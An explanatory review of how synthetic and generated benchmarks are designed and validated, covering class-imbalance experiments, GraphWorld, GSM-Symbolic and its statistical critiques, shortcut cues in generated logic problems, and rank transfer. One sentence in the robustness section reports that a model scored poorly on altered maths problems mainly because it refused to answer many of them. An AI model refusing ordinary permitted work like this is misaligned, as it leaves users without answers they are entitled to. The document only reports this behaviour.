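The simplest plan is to start from one standard dataset and change one setting at a time. With three settings at five levels each, this takes 13 datasets. This plan shows how skewed labels affect a model at the standard training set size, but the effect might be quite different with more examples. Suppose skew lowers a model's score by 20 points with 300 training examples and by 2 points with 30,000. A researcher who tested only one of these sizes would conclude that skew does great harm or that it hardly matters, depending on the size chosen.

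A *factorial design* avoids this by making a dataset for every combination of levels, here 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 datasets. The researcher can then measure the effect of skew separately at each training set size. If the effect differs between sizes, skew and training set size *interact*.

The test data should keep the same balance throughout. If the test balance changed along with the training balance, a score could change even though the model had learned nothing different. Model A, for example, scored 72.5% on an evenly split test and 86% on one with 80% yes answers.

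Even with a fixed test, the balance of a two-class training set can't change on its own. When the ratio changes, only one of the number of rare examples, the number of common examples and the total can stay the same. The table starts from 1,000 examples of each class and moves to a ratio of 16 to 1.

| What stays fixed | Common examples | Rare examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of common examples | 1,000 | 62 | 1,062 |
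| Total | 1,882 | 118 | 2,000 |
| Number of rare examples | 16,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 |

The designs in the first two rows skew the dataset and also give the model far fewer rare examples to learn from. Only the design in the third row changes the ratio without creating this shortage, but most experiments use one of the first two designs.

### The interval datasets

Japkowicz and Stephen (2002) studied how class imbalance interacts with training set size and task complexity. Their 125 datasets are based on a design from Japkowicz's *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000). Each example is a number between 0 and 1 that the model must assign to one of two classes. At complexity level $c$, the program divides the range into $2^c$ equal intervals that alternate between the classes. At level 1, numbers below 0.5 belong to one class and numbers above it to the other. At level 5 there are 32 intervals,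 so the model has to find 31 boundaries.

The other two settings are the size level $s$ and the balance level $b$. The program draws points at random within each interval, and the number of points is

$$n_{\text{common}} = \frac{5000}{32}\cdot\frac{2^s}{2^c}, \qquad n_{\text{rare}} = n_{\text{common}}\cdot\frac{2^b}{32} .$$

| Level | Intervals | Training examples before any removal | Common to rare | Share of the rare class |
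|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 312 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 625 | 8 to 1 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 2,500 | 2 to 1 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 32 | 5,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

(One of Japkowicz's worked examples, for balance level 2, has 79 rare examples in an interval where the formula gives 20.)

The number of common examples stays fixed while the rare ones disappear, as in the first row of the earlier table. At balance level 1, the training set has lost 47% of its nominal size. Substituting the first formula into the second shows how quickly the rare class thins out:

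$$n_{\text{rare}} \approx 4.88 \times 2^{\,s+b-c} .$$

In the easiest combination, $s$ and $b$ are 5 and $c$ is 1, so the rare class has 2,500 examples in its single interval. In the hardest, $s$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 5, which gives 0.61 examples per interval. That is about ten examples for 16 intervals, so at least six intervals would be empty. Japkowicz rounded up to one example per interval, for a total of 16. A single example shows that the rare class occurs nearby, but it gives almost no information about where the interval begins and ends.

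Japkowicz drew 50 test points from every interval, so each test was evenly split whatever the balance of the training data. The models were small neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between layers of simple units.

With two intervals, the networks performed well at every level of skew and every training set size. As the number of intervals grew, skew hurt performance more, at least up to level 4. Training set size did not visibly affect the gap in performance between balanced and skewed data. Japkowicz therefore suggested that the proportion between the classes matters rather than the absolute number of rare examples, although too small a class is also harmful.

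The finding about complexity is better supported than the one about size. Japkowicz ran each combination only five times, and warned that the results varied widely and showed only general trends. She also tried four network sizes for each combination and reported the best. The simplest task had only 100 test points, so an accuracy of 90% measured in a single run would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. She could easily have missed a gap that shrank moderately with size.

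Japkowicz and Stephen extended the study to decision trees, which classify by a series of yes/no tests, and to support vector machines, which use the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The decision trees were the most sensitive to skew, and the support vector machines seemed unaffected. *Foundations of Data Imbalance and Solutions for a Data Democracy* (Kulkarni, Batarseh and Chong, 2021) later summarized this work and listed four factors that determine the harm from skew: the degree of imbalance, the complexity of the task, the size of the training set and the type of model.

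The class shares of a fixed benchmark's training data are therefore a poor guide to whether skew has hurt the models trained on it. A 16 to 1 ratio may be harmless if the classes are easy to separate. It may also hurt one kind of model more than another, and part of their leaderboard gap would then come from the training data's balance. Readers can't place a real benchmark on the interval datasets' complexity scale, because nobody knows how many separate regions its classes occupy.

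### The ratio or the shortage

Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, distinguishes *relative rarity*, a skewed ratio, from *absolute rarity*, a shortage of examples. A dataset with 10 positive examples and 1,000 negative ones has the same ratio as one with 10,000 and 1,000,000, but only the first is short of examples.

Weiss also points out that some cases within a class can be rare. Among patients labelled sick, for example, many may have a common cold and very few may have botulism. On artificial data with no label errors, models learned the common cases perfectly but still made many mistakes on the rare ones. The interval datasets combine this problem with class imbalance, because at level 5 the rare class is split into 16 separate pieces. Even a benchmark with perfectly balanced labels can have too few examples of some cases within each class.

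The formula for $n_{\text{rare}}$ gives equally many rare examples to datasets with the same $s+b-c$ and the same number of intervals, so comparing them can separate the effect of having few rare examples from the effect of the class ratio. With 32 intervals, the largest dataset at 16 to 1 and the smallest balanced one both have about 10 examples in each rare interval, but the first has 156 in each common interval and the second has 10. A shortage of rare examples would hurt models about equally on both, so any extra error on the first would come from the class ratio.

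Japkowicz ran a more direct test by deleting common examples at random until the classes were equal. This adds no information about the rare class. At size level 5, with eight intervals and a 16 to 1 ratio, it leaves about 39 of the 625 examples in each common interval and removes 88% of the training set. Yet deletion generally lowered the networks' error, especially on complex tasks, so a shortage of rare examples can't have caused all the harm from imbalance.

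The rest probably arose because the networks had learned the class proportions. Suppose each example is a single measurement that follows a bell curve in each class, and the two curves are two standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally common, the best cutoff is halfway between the curves, and 84.1% of each class falls on the correct side. If one class is 16 times as common as the other, the most accurate cutoff moves towards the rare class by $\ln(16)/2$, or about 1.39 standard deviations. It then correctly classifies 99.2% of the common class and 35.0% of the rare one.

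On a test with the same 16 to 1 ratio, this cutoff scores 95.4%, compared with 84.1% for the halfway point. On an evenly split test, it scores 67.1%, and moving it back to the halfway point raises the score by 17 points to 84.1%. The model has both exact curves, so the loss doesn't come from a shortage of data.

A balanced test keeps the scoring constant, but it lowers the score of a model that has correctly learned that one class was rare in training. With the interval datasets, this happens only where the network's prediction is uncertain, because the classes never overlap. A researcher can separate this effect from a failure to learn by adjusting the trained model to the test's class shares before scoring it.

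### Real datasets with a fixed total

Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, made this adjustment. They asked how many training examples should come from each class when someone can afford only $n$ in total. They trained decision trees on 26 real datasets, using 13 class mixes for each. The rarer class originally made up between 3.9% and 49.9% of the examples in these datasets. Every training set drawn from a dataset had the same total size, and the test data kept the dataset's original class shares.

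A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and normally gives each leaf the label that most of its training examples have. If the researcher has changed the class mix, those counts are misleading. Weiss and Provost corrected them with the *oversampling ratio* $o$, which is the ratio of rare to common examples in the training set divided by the same ratio in the original data. The corrected probability that an example in a leaf belongs to the rare class is

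$$\frac{\text{rare}}{\text{rare} + o\times\text{common}} ,$$

where "rare" and "common" are the numbers of training examples of each class in the leaf. If the original ratio is 1 to 5 and the training set is balanced, $o$ is 5, so a leaf gets the rare label only if it has more than five times as many rare examples as common ones. For trees trained on balanced data, the correction reduced the error rate by an average of 10.6%, and it made things worse on only one of the 26 datasets. Weiss and Provost say that earlier studies, including work by Japkowicz, lacked such a correction and that this undoubtedly affected their results.

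The best mix depended on how they scored the trees. When they used the error rate, the original shares usually did well, although another mix was clearly better on nine datasets. Balanced training data were never among the best choices for the 12 most skewed datasets. When they instead used the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), balanced training data were among the best choices on 19 of the 26 datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff or on the class shares in the test data.

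The two measures can differ greatly, as they do on one dataset where the task is to pick out the letter A from other letters.

| Training data | Share of As | Error rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 3.9% | 2.78% | 0.772 |
| Balanced | 50% | 5.38% | 0.937 |

Training on balanced data nearly doubled the trees' error rate, raising it above the 3.9% they would get by always answering "not A". It also made them much better at ranking As above other letters. Each training set had about 585 examples, so the original mix contained about 23 As and the balanced one about 292. The gain in AUC could therefore come from the extra As, the new ratio, or both.

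Weiss and Provost also varied class mix and training set size together on seven of the larger datasets. More data improved the trees at every mix. The mix mattered less as the data grew, but it still made a difference at full size, and the best mix rarely changed much. On the adult census dataset, the smallest training set had about 68 examples. With 80% of them from the rare class, it gave a better AUC than a set twice as large with 40% or less from that class.

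A method's poor score on the rare class of a fixed benchmark may therefore reflect the mix of classes in the training data as much as the method's limits. The same method could score differently if trained on the same number of examples in a different mix. But Weiss and Provost trained only one kind of model, so their results can't show whether a different mix would change the ranking of two methods.

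### Overlapping classes

In the interval datasets, a perfect model could always be right. Real classes often overlap, so identical measurements can belong to either class. Denil and Trappenberg (2011) adapted the interval design to study this overlap in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*. Their examples lie in a square, which they divided along one side into four strips with alternating classes. They trained support vector machines on these examples, varying how far the classes overlapped at the edges of the strips, the share of the common class (from 50% to 95%), and the size of the training set (from 25 to 6,400 examples).

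When the classes didn't overlap, skew had very little effect as long as there were plenty of training examples. With 6,400 examples and the most extreme skew, the rare class still had 320, or 160 in each of its two strips. With 25 examples at the same skew, it had only one or two, and performance was poor. Denil and Trappenberg conclude that the shortage of examples causes the harm, and that imbalance alone doesn't hurt this kind of model.

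Their scoring makes this finding more convincing. They gave each test set the same skew as its training set and measured F1 on the rare class, which falls as skew increases even if the model doesn't change. A model that recognises 90% of each class has an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced test and 0.47 when the rare class is 5% of the items. F1 could stay high at every level of skew only if the models made almost no mistakes.

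The same choice weakens their other main finding. When overlap and skew were combined, F1 fell much further than the sum of their separate effects, and it dropped suddenly when the overlap setting reached about 0.6 and the common class made up about 78% of the data. They attribute this to *covert overfitting*, in which a model fits chance patterns in the training data in regions where no answer is reliably right, so ordinary checks on new data don't reveal the problem.

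But an interaction between overlap and skew would appear even with an ideal model. If the classes don't overlap, perfect answers give an F1 of 1 at any balance. If they overlap completely, the best strategy is to label every example as the rare class, which gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test and 0.10 when the rare class is 5%. Skew therefore lowers the ideal model's F1 by 0.57 when the classes overlap completely and has no effect when they don't overlap. Covert overfitting may still explain some of the fall, since the models became far more complicated as overlap grew, but measuring how much would have required a test with a fixed balance.

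Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with neural networks in *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity*. Every training set had 10,000 examples, with the rare class making up between 1% and 50%, and every test set had 2,000 examples of each class. Skew did serious harm at the three highest of ten levels of overlap and had a minimal effect at the fourth-highest. From the fifth-highest level down it had no effect, and the networks made no errors even when trained on 100 rare examples and 9,900 common ones. The harm from skew therefore does depend on overlap, and the scoring can't explain why. The class proportions the networks learned could explain much of it, as in the example with two bell curves, because Ghosh and colleagues don't describe adjusting for the difference between training and test shares.

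### The interval datasets with deeper networks

Ghosh and colleagues, who include Japkowicz, also went back to the 125 datasets. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers to test whether the networks of the early 2000s had struggled with skew because they were shallow. They drew 1,000 test points from every interval instead of 50 and published results for the smallest and largest training sets. Their metric was the *G-mean*, the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls. It is zero if a model never recognises one of the classes.

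With three hidden layers, four intervals and the smallest training sets, the G-mean was zero at the two most skewed levels. Adding layers and adding data both helped. With five layers and the largest training sets, the networks handled two and four intervals perfectly at every level of skew. The most skewed four-interval datasets have a ratio of 16 to 1 at both sizes, but the small one has about 5 examples in each rare interval and the large one has 78. On this task the ratio did no harm once the rare class had enough examples, contrary to Japkowicz's earlier suggestion that training set size made no difference.

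The shortage of data can't explain all the failures, though, because some training sets held enough information to label nearly every test point correctly. With four intervals and a balanced set of about 312 examples, the three-layer networks reached a G-mean of only about 0.7, while a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would get about 99.5% of the test points right. With 32 intervals and 5,000 balanced examples, the same rule would get about 99.7% right, but even the five-layer networks did badly.

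Some of the benefit of larger training sets may have come from longer training. Every network made 300 passes through its training set, so if the batch size was the same throughout, networks trained on the largest sets received 16 times as many weight updates as those trained on the smallest. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would also have to fix the number of updates.

On real images, depth was less useful. Ghosh and colleagues made skewed two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For the easiest pairs of garments, a network with one convolutional layer did about as well when one class had 2.5% of the examples as when the classes were balanced. For the two hardest pairs, the G-mean was about 70 points lower with the skewed data. Extra layers sometimes helped a little but often made the results worse, which the researchers attributed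 to overfitting.

In *Climb* (2025), a benchmark of methods for learning from skewed tables, simple rebalancing often made classification worse, particularly when the skew was extreme. Simple rebalancing deletes common examples, copies rare ones or gives rare ones more weight. None of these methods adds new information about the rare class, so the result is what one would expect if the main problem is a shortage of rare examples. Combining rebalancing with *ensembles*, groups of models whose predictions are combined, improved results more consistently. The conclusion can also depend on the metric, since some metrics reward finding more of the rare class and others penalise false alarms.

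These experiments suggest that a shortage of rare examples causes most of the lasting harm to performance. A skewed ratio also biases the classifier toward the common answer, which lowers its score on a balanced test but can often be reversed. These findings concern classifiers trained on the dataset in question, and they apply to language models mainly when developers train them further on skewed examples.

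### A million generated graphs

The experiments so far mostly measured how a setting affects one kind of model. *GraphWorld* (Palowitch, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) measured how the settings change the ranking of many models. These were *graph neural networks*, which make predictions about the nodes of a graph by combining information about each node with information about its neighbours. Researchers had been comparing such models on about five datasets. One of the best known is Cora, in which the nodes are research papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's field.

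GraphWorld is a generator for tasks like this. It assigns each node to a class and joins pairs of nodes at random, with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ otherwise. It also gives each node a list of numbers, its *features*, drawn from a bell curve around its class's centre. The user can vary the number of nodes, the number and relative sizes of the classes, the ratio of $p$ to $q$, the average number of neighbours, how unevenly the edges are spread, and how far apart the feature centres are.

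Palowitch and colleagues tested 13 models on more than a million such datasets for less than $120, without specialised chips. They estimate that an earlier study of three models on one large real graph would have cost over $500. In their first run they drew all the settings at random, so every combination could occur, much as in a factorial design. In the two later runs they varied one setting at a time and held the others at a default.

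They then looked at how the rankings changed with *edge homogeneity*, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The rankings shifted sharply around 0.5 and when nodes had few neighbours. Cora and the other standard datasets cover a small part of the range and mostly fall outside these regions, so the order of the models barely changes from one to the next. Testing on another dataset like Cora would therefore reveal little more about when the order changes.

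The default settings lie almost exactly where the shift occurs. With $k$ classes of equal size, the expected homogeneity is

$$\frac{p/q}{p/q + k - 1} .$$

The default for this task has five classes and a $p/q$ ratio of 3.98, which gives a homogeneity of 0.50. Palowitch and colleagues chose it by searching for the default from which changes in the other settings would affect the scores most. This makes differences between models easier to find, but the generated graphs can't be used to estimate how often such shifts occur in practice. Real graphs vary far more widely in structure than the standard benchmarks, but most have no class labels, so nobody can calculate their homogeneity.

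Averaging the results over all these graphs hid much of the effect of varying them. The table shows average AUC, multiplied by 100, for eight of the models. Each column represents a different way the researchers chose the models' *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers.

| Model | Chosen at random | Best on average in the first run | Tuned for each dataset |
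|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 63.58 | 71.56 | 81.26 |
| GraphSAGE | 64.58 | 71.55 | 78.41 |
| FiLM | 66.07 | 71.52 | 72.00 |
| Transformer | 64.07 | 71.52 | 77.67 |
| MLP | 64.14 | 71.46 | 70.92 |
| ARMA | 65.03 | 71.43 | 77.97 |
| GCN | 63.50 | 71.31 | 81.46 |
| APPNP | 62.31 | 74.16 | 79.16 |
| Datasets generated | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 7,000 |

In the middle column, six models average between 71.4 and 71.6, each with a published margin of about 0.1. One of them, MLP, ignores the edges. MLP and FiLM were among the best models when the features were informative, but they gained nothing when the edges became more informative. Most of the others gained from both. Averaged over the collection, these strengths and weaknesses nearly cancelled, as the two classes did for Models A and C in the section on label balance. Generating another million graphs from the same settings would make the averages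 more precise but would not break the tie.

Tuning spread the same six models over more than 10 points when the researchers tried up to 100 sets of hyperparameters for each model on each dataset, with only a hundredth as many datasets. APPNP came tenth of the 13 models in the first run, first in the second and fifth in the third. Each ranking therefore reflects tuning effort as well as model design. The same must be true of a fixed benchmark whose entrants tune their models to different degrees.

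Palowitch and colleagues also report that the number of nodes made almost no difference to the scores, and they suggest that small graphs are often enough for testing new designs. Their evidence is limited. The graphs covered only a fourfold range, from 128 to 512 nodes. For node classification, the models always used five nodes per class for training and another five for tuning. With five classes, that leaves 78 test nodes in the smallest graph and 462 in the largest. A larger graph therefore mainly meant a larger test set, so there was little reason to expect higher scores.

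Graph size also hardly mattered in a second task, predicting missing edges. This task is better evidence because the models trained on 80% of the edges, so larger graphs gave them more training data. But the graphs had only a few hundred nodes, and the result may not hold for the benchmark graphs that are more than a thousand times larger than the older ones.

In a third task, the models had to count how often a small pattern, a triangle with a tail, occurred in a graph. The score was the model's squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average, so 1 means the model had learned nothing useful. In the second run, a model called GIN scored 0.21, and a simple formula based only on the density of edges scored 0.52. The other 11 models all scored between 0.97 and 1.02. They were still tied, even though Palowitch and colleagues had used 400,000 generated datasets, because none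 of them could do the task.

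## Validity: what a result on generated data says about the ability it names

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test's score reflects the ability its designers say it measures. Models that fail to count a pattern in random graphs might still recognise patterns in real networks, and generating more GraphWorld datasets would not show whether they can.

Psychologists developed the idea of validity for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half (47.5%) added synthetic examples to make the benchmark larger, which can leave it less representative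 of the task. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

An inference from a generated test to an ability needs four premises:

1. The labels are correct.
2. The sampled items cover the ability.
3. No shortcut predicts the label.
4. Models that rank higher on the generated test also rank higher on real tasks.

### Correct labels and ambiguous questions

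People who write very hard questions often get the answers wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A generator with a correct solver avoids this kind of mistake.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, built a generator for school arithmetic questions. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They set a range for each variable and added conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, for a total of 5,000 items. They checked ten versions of every template by hand and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

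But a correct calculation isn't enough if the wording leaves open what to calculate. Mirzadeh and colleagues made a variant called GSM-NoOp by adding to each problem a clause they intended to be irrelevant. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were small. Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% on the ordinary generated questions to 63.1% with the extra clauses, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

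In some of the published examples, the model is clearly wrong. One problem gives today's prices and adds that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off. Another example is harder to judge. The question is how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, the difference in cost between the items left after the donation, and a careful person might read the question the same way.

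*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether ambiguity in the added clauses explains the drop in scores on NoOp questions. The original questions were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each added clause was irrelevant. On the full set, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell much as in the original study. On the 117 questions whose added clauses GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, they fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

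Ambiguity therefore probably caused much of the original drop, but this experiment can't show how much. With 117 items, a score of about 95% has a standard error of 2 points, so the test could easily miss a drop of several points. The filter, GPT-5.5, is also a language model. If it tends to misread the same clauses as the models under test, it will label those clauses ambiguous and remove the questions that would have exposed the weakness. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant. Human auditors would make the result more convincing.

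### New numbers for old problems

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they ask for more justification when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Generating new versions of its problems doesn't provide that justification. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 items, but they cover only 100 kinds of problem, all of which need only the four basic operations.

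Mirzadeh and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a model that can solve a problem can also solve it with different names and numbers. The table gives percentage scores for six of the 25 models they tested. Scores on the generated questions are averages over 50 sets of 100 questions.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 |
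| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 |

When the questions had new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the originals. One possible reason is that GSM8K questions had leaked into the models' training data.

Another possible explanation is chance, because the score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores with Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. Only three models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. But this test ignores useful information by treating the new versions as unrelated to the questions they came from. For a model that scores about 85%, it would usually detect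 only a drop of 10 points or more.

The spread of scores across the 50 generated sets allows a better check. Each set has one version of every template, and so do the original 100 questions. If the originals were ordinary versions, a model's score on them should be within about two standard deviations of its average on the generated sets 95% of the time. In the published results, nine of the 25 models fell outside that range. Eight did worse on the generated sets than on the originals, and one did better.

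Two of these nine differences may come from a copying error. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but the results table lists both at 25.6% on the new versions, with the same spread. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version scored 61% and 74% on the originals, and both are listed at 74.6% on the new versions. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are also two of the four models with significant differences in the ICLR Blogposts analysis.

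Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided this problem by rerunning 20 of the models. Their statistical model allowed each template its own difficulty, and they found significant changes for eight models. They stress that this is far fewer than the original paper implied. It is also far more than chance would produce, which is one on average. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, so a few unusually easy ones could have affected many models at once.

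Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most models because their test treated the score on the originals as exactly known. They accept that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but doubt that more statistical testing would add much to their main point.

A real drop could also come from harder arithmetic. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the program draws a total between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was 0.8 points.

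That estimate covers a single template, but Długosz and colleagues found that numbers are larger across the dataset. When they controlled for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The change may still exist for those four, because controlling for a second factor also makes the estimate less precise. When the models wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, larger numbers no longer hurt their performance.

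Whether a test should penalize arithmetic errors depends on the ability it is meant to measure. Accurate addition is part of school mathematics, but a model that chooses the right steps and then adds wrongly hasn't failed at reasoning. Bean and colleagues describe the reverse problem with AIME, which uses numbers chosen to be easy to handle without a calculator. A high score on it wouldn't predict success with awkward numbers.

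Newer models lose little accuracy when only names and numbers change, though *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports some drop for every model tested on GSM-Symbolic. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on 1,000 of the problems, and the changes broke 1.8% of them. Haiku is a small model, so larger ones probably lose less.

More drastic changes still lower scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME problems, mostly by disrupting how the text was presented. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open-weight models lost much more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

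### Logic problems sampled in two ways

A generator can cover every possible problem of some kind and still leave a shortcut. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this with simple logic problems. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, sad". The model has to decide whether a given statement about Alice follows from them. The *depth* of a problem is the number of rules the model has to chain together, from 0 to 6.

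Two samplers generated the problems. The *rule-priority* sampler draws facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. The *label-priority* sampler first assigns true or false to each statement at random, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both can produce every problem in the set, but in different proportions.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early, small language model, on problems from each sampler. They generated 560,000 problems with each sampler and held some back for testing. They also showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem up to depth 10. The table gives its accuracy in percent after ordinary training.

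| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic are the same in every row, so a model that had learned them would do well throughout. Training on both samplers together didn't solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the same mixture, but only 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the label-priority sampler slightly so that true statements had more alternative proofs.

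Balancing true and false answers across the whole dataset can't prevent this. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rule-priority data, about half of the problems with 38 rules had the answer "true", but 92.7% of those with 80 rules did. The directed graphs described earlier have the same property, since adding an edge can't remove a path.

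Zhang and colleagues then balanced the answers at each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original rule-priority data scored 7.2 points lower at depth 6 on this balanced data than on the original. They attribute the whole drop to the model's reliance on the number of rules. But a model trained on the balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on it, so the balanced problems seem to be somewhat harder, and the shortcut probably accounts for closer to 5 points.

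Removing one cue by balancing the training data raised accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the errors remained.

Removing many cues at once quickly becomes too expensive. Suppose a share $p$ of the problems with some combination of features have the answer "true", where $p$ is more than half. To end up with as many of these problems as before, half of them false, the program must generate

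$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems and discard the surplus. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so $k$ is about 5.5. If the average length of the rules is also within a narrow range, 97.5% are true and $k$ is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and $k$ is about 56. There are countless such combinations, and some are more lopsided still. Balancing the number of rules alone took 20 hours on a 40-core computer.

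Even unlimited computing power wouldn't remove every cue, because any calculation that partly works out the answer will predict the label better than chance. Checking the edges at X and Y did so in the graph test.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. But the model may have learned to chain a few rules and guessed on longer problems, since after training on rule-priority problems it still scored 96.0% on label-priority problems at depth 3. Either way, its score of 95.5% at depth 6 greatly overstates its ability to solve long problems. The experiment used a small model trained only to give the answer, so it doesn't show that current language models, which can write out their steps, would fail in the same way. The result still gives designers a good reason to test on a second sampler.

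### Whether rankings carry over

A generated test can be useful even if its scores are too high or too low, as long as it puts models in the right order. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats this as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

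*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared how synthetic and human-written questions rank systems that look up documents before answering. The two sets of questions mostly produced similar rankings when the systems differed only in how they retrieved text, but the rankings often disagreed when the systems used different language models. The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than the human-written ones, and GPT-4o wrote them, which may have favoured answers in its own style.

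*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found a similar bias when comparing search systems from a 2023 competition. Rankings on synthetic and real queries had a moderate to high correlation, but nearly all kinds of system scored higher on the synthetic queries, and systems based on GPT models tended to benefit most. Synthetic questions can also be too easy to separate models. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), models' scores hardly differed on one easy set written by GPT-4.1-mini, and the set's rank correlation with the human benchmark was 0.753.

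In these three studies, language models wrote the questions. A program that fills in templates does not favour any model family, but its problems may be less like real ones. Orzechowski and Moore, who built the DIGEN tables, acknowledge that it may be impossible to know whether generated patterns match those in real data. GraphWorld's rankings changed with the settings of the generator, which is another reason for caution.

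A high rank correlation can also be misleading. With 20 models, reversing the order of the top five still leaves a correlation of 0.97, even though anyone who picked the top-ranked model would get the fifth best. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that abilities estimated from benchmark scores often turn out to be stand-ins for model size, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Two tests of unrelated abilities could therefore rank a mixed group of small and large models in much the same order.

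More convincing evidence would come from comparing models of similar size. Their scores on a generated path-finding test, for example, should agree more closely with their scores on real route-planning tasks than with their scores on a vocabulary test. Psychologists call agreement with the related tasks *convergent validity* and the lack of agreement with the unrelated test *discriminant validity*. Only 35.2% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their results with another benchmark's results for a similar ability.

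Predicting an actual error rate is harder than predicting a ranking. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, divide the possible items into regions and prove that, with unlimited data,

$$\text{real error} \;\geq\; \text{synthetic error} - \sum_i p_i\, d_i .$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of real items in region $i$, and $d_i$ is the average absolute difference between the model's errors on a real item and a generated item from that region. The bound tightens as the generator imitates real data more closely.

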